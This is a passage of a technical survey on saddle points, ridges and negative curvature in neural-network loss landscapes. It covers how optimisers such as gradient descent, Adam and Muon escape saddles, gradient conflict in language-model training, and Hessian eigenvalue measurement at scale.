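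Depth produces non-strict saddles, which have no direction of negative curvature. A model that multiplies two weights to match a target of 1 has the loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, which is close to $\tfrac12-ab$ near the origin. The curvatures there are 1 and −1, so the saddle is strict. With three weights, the loss is close to $\tfrac12-abc$, and every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the saddle is non-strict. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reviews proofs that linear networks, which have no non-linear units, have only strict saddles with one hidden layer, but have non-strict saddles when they are deeper, for example at the origin.

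Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, calculated how long the saddle at the origin delays training. They assumed that the layers start equally strong and already aligned with the patterns in the target, so that each pattern grows independently. If all the weights start at a small size $a$, the delay grows as $\ln(1/a)$ with two layers of weights, as $1/a$ with three and as $1/a^2$ with four. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives an escape law for non-linear networks too. In those networks, several patterns feed a single growing signal and first escape together rather than one by one.

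Some avoidance results extend to non-strict saddles. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves one for "tamed weakly strict" saddles. But no theorem can cover all non-strict saddles, because $x^3$ is a counterexample.

### Noise can also hold a model at a saddle

Batch gradient noise can help an optimiser leave a saddle point only if some of the noise is along the escape direction. Lee and colleagues note that batch noise often does not have a large component in every direction, and Du and colleagues expected stochastic gradient descent to be exponentially slow in the worst case too.

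Noise that vanishes at a saddle can even pull a model towards it. For example, suppose the next token in the previous section's two-parameter language model differs from the current one only 55% of the time. At the origin, the population loss then has a curvature of −0.05 along $u=v$. The loss on a batch of one prediction has a curvature of −0.5 if the two tokens differ and +0.5 if they are the same. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.25 or 0.75, respectively.

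The average factor is 1.025, so the distance averaged over many runs grows. But a typical stretch of 100 steps has 55 of one kind and 45 of the other, and

$$1.25^{55}\times0.75^{45}\approx0.51.$$

The typical run therefore approaches the saddle, while a few runs account for the growing average. The typical run escapes with a learning rate of 0.1 or with large enough batches. Roughly, it approaches the saddle when $\eta$ times the mean squared batch curvature is more than $2|\lambda|$. Cai and colleagues study quadratic losses with random curvature of this kind, but they define stability by the mean squared distance. By that measure, the saddle is unstable even when nearly every run ends up at it.

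In this example the noise vanishes at the saddle because the model's sign-flip symmetry holds for every batch. Saddles that come from symmetry are therefore natural candidates for trapping an optimiser this way. Trapping also requires large steps, noisy batches and weak negative curvature, so the example gives no reason to expect training to stop at strongly curved saddles.

### Newton's method and its repair

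Newton's method moves towards saddles because it divides the slope along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the curvature $\lambda$ in that direction. At a distance $v$ from a saddle along an eigenvector, the slope is $\lambda v$, so the step is $-v$ whatever the sign of $\lambda$. Where the curvature is negative, this step goes uphill to the saddle.

Dauphin and colleagues fixed this by dividing by $|\lambda|$ instead. In their saddle-free Newton method, the step is still $-v$ where the curvature is positive, but $+v$ where it is negative. On $f$, a saddle-free step from (2, 1) lands at (0, 2) instead of on the saddle point. The distance from the saddle point along a downward direction doubles at each step, however weak the curvature is, so moving from 0.001 to 0.1 takes 7 steps.

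An older remedy, damping, adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, large enough to make them all positive. One strongly negative direction therefore slows the escape along all the weakly negative ones. If the most negative curvature is −3 and the constant is 4, the step along a direction with curvature −0.03 is only 0.03/3.97, or 0.8%, of the distance from the saddle in that direction.

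Dauphin and colleagues derived the absolute value by limiting the step $\delta$ to where a linear approximation of the loss stays close to the quadratic one. The two differ by $\tfrac12|\delta^\top H\delta|$, which is never more than $\tfrac12\delta^\top|H|\delta$, where $|H|$ is the Hessian with its eigenvalues replaced by their absolute values. The saddle-free step goes as far downhill on the linear approximation as a limit on this bound allows. For larger networks, they computed $|H|$ only within a small set of directions and added damping, but each step still takes much more computation than a step of gradient descent.

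### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Near a saddle, successive steps along a downward direction all point the same way, so they build up. The distance then grows by a factor $r$ per step, where

$$r^2-(1+\beta+\eta|\lambda|)\,r+\beta=0.$$

With momentum $\beta=0.9$ and zero initial velocity, the 156-step escape takes 38 steps. For weak curvature the speed-up approaches $1/(1-\beta)$, which is tenfold here. Plain gradient descent with a ten times larger learning rate would do about as well, so momentum has no particular advantage at saddles with this setting. It can help more if $\beta$ is closer to 1, because the growth per step can then approach $\sqrt{\eta|\lambda|}$, which is much larger than $\eta|\lambda|$ when the curvature is weak. *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* (2017) proves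 an advantage of this kind for a version with random perturbations.

Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Without noise, the average and the estimate shrink together near a saddle, so the step stays close to $\eta$ and the distance from the saddle grows by a fixed amount each step rather than a fixed percentage. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Sabanayagam and Lucey show, for a simplified Adam without memory, that once the gradient is far below this constant, the method behaves like gradient descent and is similarly slow to leave the saddle.

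The table shows how many steps each method needs to reach a distance of 0.1 in the quadratic example. Step sizes are not equivalent across methods, so changes along each row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Method | From 0.001, λ = −3 | From 0.000001, λ = −3 | From 0.001, λ = −0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 156 | 390 | 15,350 |
| The same with momentum 0.9 | 38 | 90 | 1,590 |
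| Saddle-free Newton | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Fixed step of 0.001 (Adam without noise) | 99 | 100 | 99 |

With noisy batches, the typical gradient size that Adam divides by is mostly noise. If the noise has size $s$, the useful part of the step is about $\eta|\lambda|v/s$, so growth is exponential again, at a rate that depends on the curvature. Theorists disagree about whether this helps Adam escape. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* cites a proof that adaptive methods escape faster because they make the noise equally strong in all directions. Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, argue that on very flat saddles the noise is much larger than the signal, so AdamW (Adam with weight decay) wanders at random for longer as the number of parameters $D$ grows.

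That second argument needs caution. The formal theorem shows that the time is at least proportional to $\sqrt D$, while elsewhere the paper gives $D/\lambda^2$, a far stronger claim. The simulations support a slowdown, but they used artificial saddles built to fit the noise model. A further test mapped the loss around one weight matrix in a language model of 160 million parameters, but it did not establish that the model was near a saddle.

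### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser for weight matrices that developers have used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal, so a very weak pattern gets about as large a step as a dominant one.

In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied Muon when two matrices are trained so that their product matches a target. Gradient descent from small weights stalls near one saddle after another and learns the strongest pattern first. Under idealised Muon, once the matrices are aligned with the target, all patterns grow by the same fixed amount per step and training doesn't stall along the way. Sabanayagam and Lucey extend this to deeper linear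 networks, where the delay stays bounded however small the initial weights are.

Muon can still fail to leave a saddle point. Rhee and colleagues describe runs that jump back and forth across the origin when the weights start badly misaligned and the steps are too large. For example, with a single pair of weights and a target of 1, steps of 0.2 move the weights from (−0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.1) and back indefinitely. Muon also doesn't slow down near a minimum. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) links this constant speed to both its fast early progress and its tendency to overshoot late in training unless the learning rate falls.

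Two features of practical Muon weaken the idealised result. First, Muon equalises the strengths only approximately, using a few rounds of a polynomial formula. In the version Long and colleagues describe, five rounds amplify a very weak pattern by at most $3.4445^5$, or about 485 times, so a pattern a million times weaker than the rest stays weak. In *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, Long (2026) analysed a simpler formula on a small two-layer network and found that, under certain conditions, enough rounds let the run bypass the first saddle that gradient descent would approach and reach a lower loss. Four rounds were enough in one constructed example, but there is no general rule for small numbers of rounds.

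The other feature is batch noise. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed that when the noise is much larger than the gradient, Muon's average step becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again. The model then learns strong patterns first, as in gradient descent. In their two-layer model, growth from tiny weights still takes a bounded time, so the long delays don't fully return, but they become more pronounced with depth. In experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches led to simpler internal representations, as the theory predicts.

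An optimiser that passes saddles quickly may generalise less well. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained a small linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats through a shared layer, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Stochastic gradient descent found a solution that also worked for the unseen pairings. A simplified Muon fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the unseen ones. They suggest that learning patterns one at a time, with a saddle between them, steers gradient descent towards structure that the pairings share. This is a toy task, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

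### When a saddle delays training

The closer a run passes to a saddle, the more the saddle slows it. When gradient descent on $f$ starts from (2, 1), the slope begins at 3.6 and rises from the first step, so the loss curve shows no sign of the saddle. From (2, 0.000001), the slope falls from 2 to about 0.09 over about 325 steps before rising again, which makes the loss curve look like it has a plateau.

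Saddles with high loss and a large share of negative curvatures, the kind that worried Dauphin and colleagues, are not necessarily the hardest to leave. The speed of escape depends mostly on the most negative curvature, and a run close to the saddle is probably displaced from it along at least one strongly negative direction. Long delays are more likely at saddles with only weak negative curvature or none, at saddles that come in a sequence like the one Du and colleagues built, and at symmetric saddles under heavy noise. Small initial weights add to the delay because they start the run near the saddle at the origin.

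The sum of all the learning rates used in training gives a rough test of whether a model had time to escape a saddle. If plain gradient descent runs for 100,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.01, the sum is 1,000. A lasting negative curvature of just −0.012 is then enough to move the model from a distance of 0.000001 from the saddle to a distance of 0.1. For Adam or Muon, the curvature would first have to be rescaled to account for how they change the step. A model could still finish near a strict saddle if it got there late, when the learning rate was close to zero and the remaining steps added too little to the sum for it to escape.

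## Would conflicting pulls between basins leave a model on a ridge?

A language model learns from novels, computer code, web pages and much else, and a change that lowers its loss on one kind of text can raise it on another. Perhaps such conflicts could hold a model on a ridge between several basins. The argument for this needs four claims:

1. Different parts of the training data pull the parameters towards different basins.
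2. At some parameter setting these pulls cancel, so the gradient is zero.
3. That setting is a saddle point on a ridge, and not a compromise at the bottom of a basin of its own.
4. Training reaches that setting, or one close to it, and stays there.

No published work appears to make this whole argument for language models, so it is best treated as a hypothesis whose parts researchers have tested separately. The nearest thing to it is an analogy in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (Reddy and Liu, 2026), which compares a model trained on conflicting values to a physical system with "geometric frustration", in which the parts cannot all reach their lowest energy at once. For example, suppose three magnets at the corners of a triangle can each point up or down, and each pair has less energy if the two point in opposite directions. At least one pair has to point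 the same way. Six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy, and the magnets settle into one of these compromises, so frustration alone does not put a system on a ridge. A LessWrong post, *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, guesses that heavier pre-training puts a model deeper into a basin, which is the opposite of the ridge hypothesis.

### Do different data pull in different directions?

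Researchers who train one network on several tasks compare the tasks' gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Gradients conflict when their cosine similarity is negative. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) explains that a step along the average gradient can then make one of the tasks worse. But according to *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because their average is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They do harm when one is also much longer than the other and the loss has high positive curvature, as in a steep valley rather than on a ridge.

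In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured gradient conflict during language-model pre-training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains. The cosine similarity between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and between domains it was mostly positive. The similarity started high and declined during training. A method that edits conflicting gradients did no better than mixing the data, because there was rarely anything to edit.

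These conflicts are too mild for the gradients of whole languages to cancel. For six gradients to add up to zero, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of −0.2 or lower, whatever their lengths (for $K$ gradients, $-1/(K-1)$ or lower). Sampling noise pushes measured similarities towards zero, so the true conflict may be somewhat stronger than measured.

Individual tokens conflict much more. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that the loss improves quickly at first and then abruptly slows down. To see why, they measured how far the changes $\Delta\ell_i$ in the losses of individual tokens cancel:

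$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}.$$

$D$ is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction, and 1 if the improvements and setbacks cancel completely. During the slowdown it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone cuts the overall improvement tenfold. The changes in individual tokens' losses also became smaller, but this reduced the improvement by only a factor of 1.5. Mircea and colleagues call the cancellation zero-sum learning, and it comes mainly from opposed gradients. *SPICE* (2026) also reports that conflicts between individual training examples are common in language models.

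The token-level and language-level results are compatible because much of a token's gradient is specific to that token and averages out over many tokens. The tokens of a language share the remaining part, which can agree well with the shared part of another language's gradient.

Conflict between examples is also weak evidence of the landscape's shape. At any critical point the examples' gradients add up to zero, so they must oppose each other unless they are all zero. This holds at the bottom of a basin as well as on a ridge. The same problem affects an experiment in *GRAIN* (2026), which fine-tuned RoBERTa-large twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. One run went well, while the other suffered chronic cancellation, in which random halves of a batch had opposing gradients and the model failed to fit the data. But two halves of a batch always have nearly opposite gradients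 if the gradient of the whole batch is close to zero, so the pattern shows that a run has stalled but not at what kind of point.

Pre-training can even reduce conflict on new data. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared pre-trained language models with randomly initialised ones on forecasting numerical time series. In the pre-trained models, the gradients of different examples were well aligned from the first step. In the randomly initialised models, alignment stayed near zero until between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall.

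### What kind of point lies where the pulls cancel?

Suppose half of the data has the loss $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$ and the other half has the loss $\tfrac12(x+a)^2$. The two halves pull $x$ towards $a$ and $-a$ respectively, and the pulls cancel at $x=0$. The average of the two losses is $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12a^2$, which has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1 everywhere, so there is no ridge between the two targets, however far apart they are.

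The same two losses can also be combined in a way that does produce a ridge:

$$-\ln\!\Big[\tfrac12e^{-(x-a)^2/2}+\tfrac12e^{-(x+a)^2/2}\Big]=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{a^2}{2}-\ln\cosh(ax).$$

The curvature at 0 is now $1-a^2$. If $a$ is less than 1, there is still only one basin. If $a=2$, the curvature is −3, and a barrier of about 1.31 separates two minima close to 2 and −2.

| $x$ | Average of the two losses, $a=2$ | Combined by the second formula, $a=2$ |
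|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.69 |

With one parameter, the top of the barrier is a local maximum. Adding a second parameter $y$ and a term $\tfrac12y^2$ turns it into a saddle of index 1, much like the one in the two-basin example $g$.

The average of the two losses is low only where both are fairly low, whereas the second formula gives a low value wherever either is low. Two alternative solutions therefore create a ridge, while two demands that the model has to meet together lead to a compromise.

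Pre-training minimises the average loss over tokens, and the Hessian of an average is the average of the Hessians, so opposed gradients contribute nothing to the curvature. The average loss can therefore bend downward in some direction only if the loss on at least one part of the data bends downward in that direction. In the second formula, however, opposed gradients do affect the curvature, which at 0 is the average curvature, 1, minus the variance of the two gradients, $a^2$.

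Conflicting pulls can leave a ridge between them, provided that each pull weakens with distance and so is weak where the model is most wrong. For example, the loss $\ln(1+(x-a)^2)$ pulls $x$ towards $a$, but the pull weakens once $x$ is more than 1 away from $a$. For $a=2$, the average of this loss and its mirror image has a curvature of −0.24 at $x=0$, with a minimum on each side. Whether this applies to language models depends on how the next-token loss behaves when the model is very wrong.

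### One context with two continuations

Suppose that a context is followed equally often by two different tokens. Let the model give the first token the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the number $z$ is its logit, and the second token the rest. The average loss is

$$\mathcal L(z)=\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-z})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{z}).$$

At $z=0$, each occurrence of the first token pulls the logit up with a strength of ½, and each occurrence of the second pulls it down with the same strength. The pulls cancel, the model gives each token a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.693. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25, so the point is a minimum. If the model moves to $z=2$, which favours the first token, the loss rises to 1.13. The pull of the next-token loss on the logit grows with distance, approaching 1 as the model becomes more wrong.

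Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found conflicts of this kind in real data. One of their examples from text is a colon, which is often followed by either "the" or a line break. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, where a bright blue background usually means a plane, but not always. Early in training, the network moved into a narrow valley that balanced the opposing gradients. As the valley became steeper, the steps began to overshoot. The loss then rose on the planes and fell on other images with blue backgrounds, and soon afterward the reverse happened. They saw the same pattern in transformers trained on text, and their measurements suggest that such groups oppose each other along the directions of largest positive curvature. Strong conflict therefore came with strong upward curvature,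 whereas the ridge hypothesis needs downward curvature.

A positive curvature in the logit does not guarantee a positive curvature in the parameters, because the logit depends on the parameters in a complicated way. If the first token really follows with frequency $q$, the Hessian for this context is

$$H=p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top+(p-q)\,\nabla^2z.$$

Only the second term can have a negative eigenvalue, and it vanishes when the model's probability is correct, $p=q$. Negative curvature therefore comes from remaining errors in the model's predictions. A context with two equally common continuations contributes none once the model gives each a probability of one half.

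In the two-parameter language model from the earlier sections, where $z=uv$, the negative curvature at the origin shrinks as the conflict becomes more even. The origin gives both continuations a probability of one half. If the next token differs from the current one 90% of the time, the most negative curvature there is −0.4. At 55%, it is −0.05. At 50%, where the conflict is evenly balanced, it is zero and the origin is a minimum.

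### Two contexts that the model has to tell apart

Many conflicts disappear when the model uses more of the context. For example, the word "pain" is followed by different words in English than in French, where it means bread, but the preceding text usually shows which language it is.

Suppose context A is always followed by one token and context B by another. A model with a single shared logit $b$ does best at $b=0$, where its loss is 0.693. Add a weight $w$ that raises the logit in context A and lowers it in context B. The pulls on $b$ still cancel at $b=w=0$, but the loss falls as $w$ increases, so this is no longer a critical point and the model learns to tell the contexts apart.

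The result changes if the model has to build this distinction from two weights, $w=uv$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal L(u,v,b)=\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-uv-b})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-uv+b}).$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the curvatures are 0.25, 0.5 and −0.5, so the origin is a saddle of index 1. The loss there is high, at 0.693, since it can get arbitrarily close to zero elsewhere. Conflicting pulls can therefore cancel at a saddle point even under the ordinary next-token loss.

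However, in both basins beside this saddle, the model predicts contexts A and B equally well. $u$ and $v are both positive in one basin and both negative in the other. The ridge therefore separates two equivalent ways of telling the contexts apart, not the separate solutions for A and B that the argument is about. The conflict keeps $b$ at zero, while the downward curvature comes from the product of two weights and the remaining error.

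Dauphin and colleagues describe an older example of such a saddle. In 1995, Saad and Solla studied a small network that learned to imitate another network. Early in training, its hidden units all computed similar functions and learning nearly stopped. Learning resumed when the units began to compute different functions, which moved the network along directions of negative curvature.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether language models undergo what physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking, a fall from a balanced state into one of several equivalent ones. They fine-tuned models on sentences in which the correct word had to overtake a near-synonym, and tracked a measure of how far each model had committed to the correct word. The measure sometimes jumped, as it would if the model had been balanced between the two words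 and then fallen to one side, but they ruled out this explanation after following the measure through every gradient step. They warn against extending their numerical results to fine-tuning in general, so the finding counts against a ridge only in this setting.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for outputs it produces itself. A pull can therefore weaken where the model is most wrong, because a model that almost never produces the right output almost never gets rewarded for it.

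Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out the consequences for a tiny example in *Ray Interference*. A model chooses between two actions in each of two situations. The first action earns a reward of 1 in one situation, and the second earns it in the other. The model has one parameter for each situation and a shared parameter that favours the first action over the second. A change in the shared parameter that helps in one situation hurts in the other, and the cosine similarity between the gradients for the two situations is −½ everywhere.

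Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of the right action in the two situations. In reinforcement learning, the gradient for situation $k$ is proportional to $J_k(1-J_k)$, which is close to zero when the model is nearly always wrong or nearly always right. Under the cross-entropy loss used in pre-training, the gradient is proportional to $1-J_k$, so it is largest when the model is nearly always wrong.

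Suppose $J_1=0.05$ and $J_2=0.2$. With reinforcement learning, the second situation pulls harder, so $J_1$ falls while $J_2$ rises. By the time the model masters the second situation, it almost never tries the right action in the first, so the reward barely improves for a long time. With cross-entropy, $J_1$ rises from the start. Schaul and colleagues proved that this supervised version has no saddle points or plateaus, although its gradients conflict just as much. With more situations, reinforcement learning passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

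Even on the reinforcement-learning plateau, learning is slow because both pulls are weak, not because they cancel. One is weak because the model has already learned that situation, and the other because the model hardly ever gets a reward in the other situation. The plateau lies near saddle points where one probability is exactly 0 and the other exactly 1, which would take infinitely large parameters to reach. The conflict between the pulls only steers the run towards the plateau.

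Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models after pre-training. One common method, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DaGRPO* (2025) notes that good and bad responses often share some of their text, such as a standard opening. GRPO raises the probability of the shared tokens for the good response and lowers it for the bad one, so the two updates can nearly cancel. This does not make the whole gradient zero, because the rest of the responses can still move the model.

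### Curvature after training on conflicting values

Reddy and Liu trained small language models on requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a seller wants help making a 10-watt charger sound as fast as competitors' chargers without featuring its wattage prominently, so helpfulness conflicts with honesty. The researchers trained some models directly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a second model to score the answers. They first trained others on example answers, with or without written reasoning. In the "annealing" version, the reasoning started with a broad look at the conflict and then narrowed to a decision.

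Reddy and Liu then estimated the largest Hessian eigenvalue of each model's loss on held-out requests:

| Training | Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 4,084 | 3,012 |
| Example answers first | 1,403 | 952 |
| Example answers with reasoning first | 1,346 | 843 |
| Example answers with "annealing" reasoning first | 1,218 | 809 |

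They conclude that training directly on conflicting values with a single reward makes the landscape unstable. However, the largest eigenvalue measures sharpness, the loss's strongest upward curvature, and doesn't measure negative curvature. For example, a bowl with curvatures of 1 and 1 has the same largest eigenvalue as the saddle with curvatures of 1 and −3.

Their plots of the loss along the two sharpest directions do not indicate a saddle either. The plot for the Qwen model trained only with reinforcement learning shows an incline, so the model was on a slope of that loss, not at a critical point. The high eigenvalues also cannot be attributed to value conflict, because all the models were trained on conflicting requests and there was no comparison with ordinary requests. The models with the highest eigenvalues were also the only ones never trained on example answers.

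### Would training stay on the ridge?

At a learning rate of 0.01, any displacement from the ridge between the two wells at $a=2$ grows by 3% per step, as in the previous section's example. Even when conflicting data balance the pulls on average, the mixture varies from batch to batch, which makes such displacements hard to avoid. If one batch has a net pull of 2 at the top of the ridge, it moves the parameter 0.02 to one side. The parameter then reaches 0.1 in about 54 more steps, even if all the later batches are perfectly balanced.

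An exact symmetry can remove this noise. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied sets of parameter settings that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave, whatever batches it draws. For example, two hidden units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and no noise pushes them apart. Near such a set, noise can trap a typical run, as it did at the saddle in the previous section.

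For a ridge with one direction across it, Chen and colleagues' condition for trapping is essentially the same as the rough condition given there. With a curvature of −3, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of one example, trapping requires the gradient noise of a single example to be more than 8 times as large as the slope, and with batches of 100, more than 80 times. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs cases in which training ends at a local maximum, one of them with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam.

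Trapping by noise alone is much harder when more directions lead away from the set. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, derived a sufficient condition for trapping. Noise that is equally strong in all these directions can meet the condition by itself only if there is just one of them. Two hidden units in a large language model can differ in thousands of weights, so the condition would also require an inward pull from either weight decay or the loss. If the pull came from the loss, the set would not be a ridge. Real gradient noise is uneven, so this is not a strict limit, but it makes noise a less likely explanation for large models.

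Weight decay may well matter more. Ramachandran and Sra observed that it helped drive hidden units together in their AdamW training runs. In the two-parameter language model, a penalty of $0.05(u^2+v^2)$ would add 0.1 to both curvatures at the origin. If the next token differs 55% of the time, this changes the most negative curvature from −0.05 to 0.05. Training could then stay at the origin permanently, but only because the penalty makes the origin a minimum of the total loss.

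The saddle with two contexts also has an exact symmetry, because every example's gradient along $u$ and $v$ is zero at the origin. But noise cannot trap the model there in the same way. As long as $b$ is zero, both contexts have the same downward curvature along $u=v$, so this curvature does not vary between batches. At a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent takes about 920 steps to move from a distance of 0.001 from the saddle to a distance of 0.1.

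A model would stay longer on a very flat ridge. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 million and 170 million parameters and found that the largest curvatures spiked after the first update, then fell sharply early in training. Later, smaller and therefore noisier batches led to wider low-loss regions. But these are again measurements of upward curvature or of random slices. Their theory of late training assumes that the model is near a minimum, so it is not evidence that the model is not on a ridge.

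Training could also stop before the model has moved away from a ridge. Developers usually end pre-training when they have used up the planned data or computing time, whether or not the loss is still falling. In the runs that Mircea and colleagues analysed, the pulls of individual tokens cancelled almost completely after the slowdown, but the loss kept falling. For OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, it fell from 2.64 at the slowdown to 2.03 at the end. A model that stops during such a descent might be close to a ridge, but the pulls on it do not fully cancel, so nothing would keep it there if training continued.

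## How much negative curvature do large language models have?

A ridge or a saddle point needs negative curvature, which researchers can measure even in models with billions of parameters. Their results so far differ widely. During the pre-training of models with up to 787 million parameters, the strongest negative curvature stayed below a tenth of the strongest positive curvature in magnitude. In a finished model with 70 billion parameters, it was nearly four times the strongest positive curvature. These results could both be correct, because the studies used different data and different versions of the Hessian.

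### Measuring a matrix that is too large to write out

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes far less memory than storing the Hessian. The product $Hv$ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$, so one can estimate it from the gradients at two nearby points:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

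For $f(x,y)=\tfrac12(x^2-3y^2)$ at the point (2, 1), take $v=(0,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The two gradients are (2, −3.3) and (2, −2.7), so the formula gives $Hv=(0,-3)$. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top Hv$, which is −3 here.

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, the two gradients are so close that rounding errors swamp their difference. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, calculate that the best step is about 0.001 to 0.01 for 32-bit numbers and about 0.1 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. They also tried different steps on Pythia-160M, an open model trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The eigenvalues showed clear structure only with steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. With steps of 0.00001 or 0.01, they looked like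 those of a random matrix.

The alternative is to differentiate twice, by taking the gradient of $\nabla\mathcal L\cdot v$. This avoids having to choose $\varepsilon$, and Cai and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much compute as three ordinary gradients. However, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the fast attention code in modern language models often lacks the second derivatives this method needs.

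Measuring curvature one layer at a time would take less computation, but it can miss negative curvature. For example, if the loss is $-ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are weights in different layers, the curvature along each weight alone is zero, but along $a=b$ it is −1. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev found that leaving out the interactions between layers gave an average error of 94% in the Hessian-vector product $Hv$.

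### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method turns these products into approximate eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector of length 1, called the probe. Each round multiplies the newest vector by $H$, subtracts the part of the result that lies along the existing vectors, and scales the remainder to length 1 to get the next vector. After $m$ rounds, the numbers from these steps form a small $m\times m$ matrix whose eigenvalues, the Ritz values, approximate those of $H$. The most extreme ones usually become accurate first.

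The Hessian of $f$ has entries 1 and −3 on its diagonal. From the probe $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the first product is $(1,-3)/\sqrt2$. Its component along the probe is −1, and the remainder has length 2 and points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The second round gives another −1, so the small matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and −3. Two rounds are enough for an exact answer because $f$ has only two parameters.

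In a language model, a few rounds cannot find every eigenvalue and can miss the most extreme ones. But each Ritz value is the actual curvature along some direction, so without rounding errors it can't lie outside the range of the true eigenvalues.

Each Ritz value also has a weight, which is the share of the probe's squared length that belongs to it. In a model with $N$ parameters, a random probe has on average $1/N$ of its squared length along each eigenvector, so multiplying a weight by $N$ gives a rough count of the eigenvalues near its Ritz value. The Ritz values and their weights approximate the spectral density, the distribution of all the eigenvalues. Averaging over several probes makes this approximation more accurate.

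Rounding errors gradually make the Lanczos vectors less orthogonal. The method then finds the same extreme eigenvalues again, producing duplicates called "ghosts". *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its overlap with every earlier one, which requires storing all of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a single vector takes 280 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

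In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) therefore left out this correction for the largest models. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, several ghosts had appeared by round 25, so Granziol often stopped at ten rounds in the largest experiments. Each product for the largest model also took three hours on eight GPUs, which was another reason to stop early. Ghosts inflate the number of extreme eigenvalues but hardly affect the range, because they are copies of real ones.

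### Why one batch exaggerates negative curvature

Computing $Hv$ over the whole training set is too expensive, so researchers use a sample. This makes the smallest eigenvalue look too negative on average. Let $u$ be the direction in which the population Hessian $H$ bends downward most. The smallest eigenvalue of a batch Hessian $H_B$ is its lowest curvature in any direction, so it cannot be higher than the curvature along $u$. Averaging over batches gives

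$$\mathbb E[\lambda_{\min}(H_B)]\le\mathbb E[u^\top H_Bu]=u^\top Hu=\lambda_{\min}(H).$$

Suppose there are only two batches, and their Hessians are diagonal with entries (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Each Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is −1. The average Hessian has diagonal entries (1, 1), so the population loss has no negative curvature.

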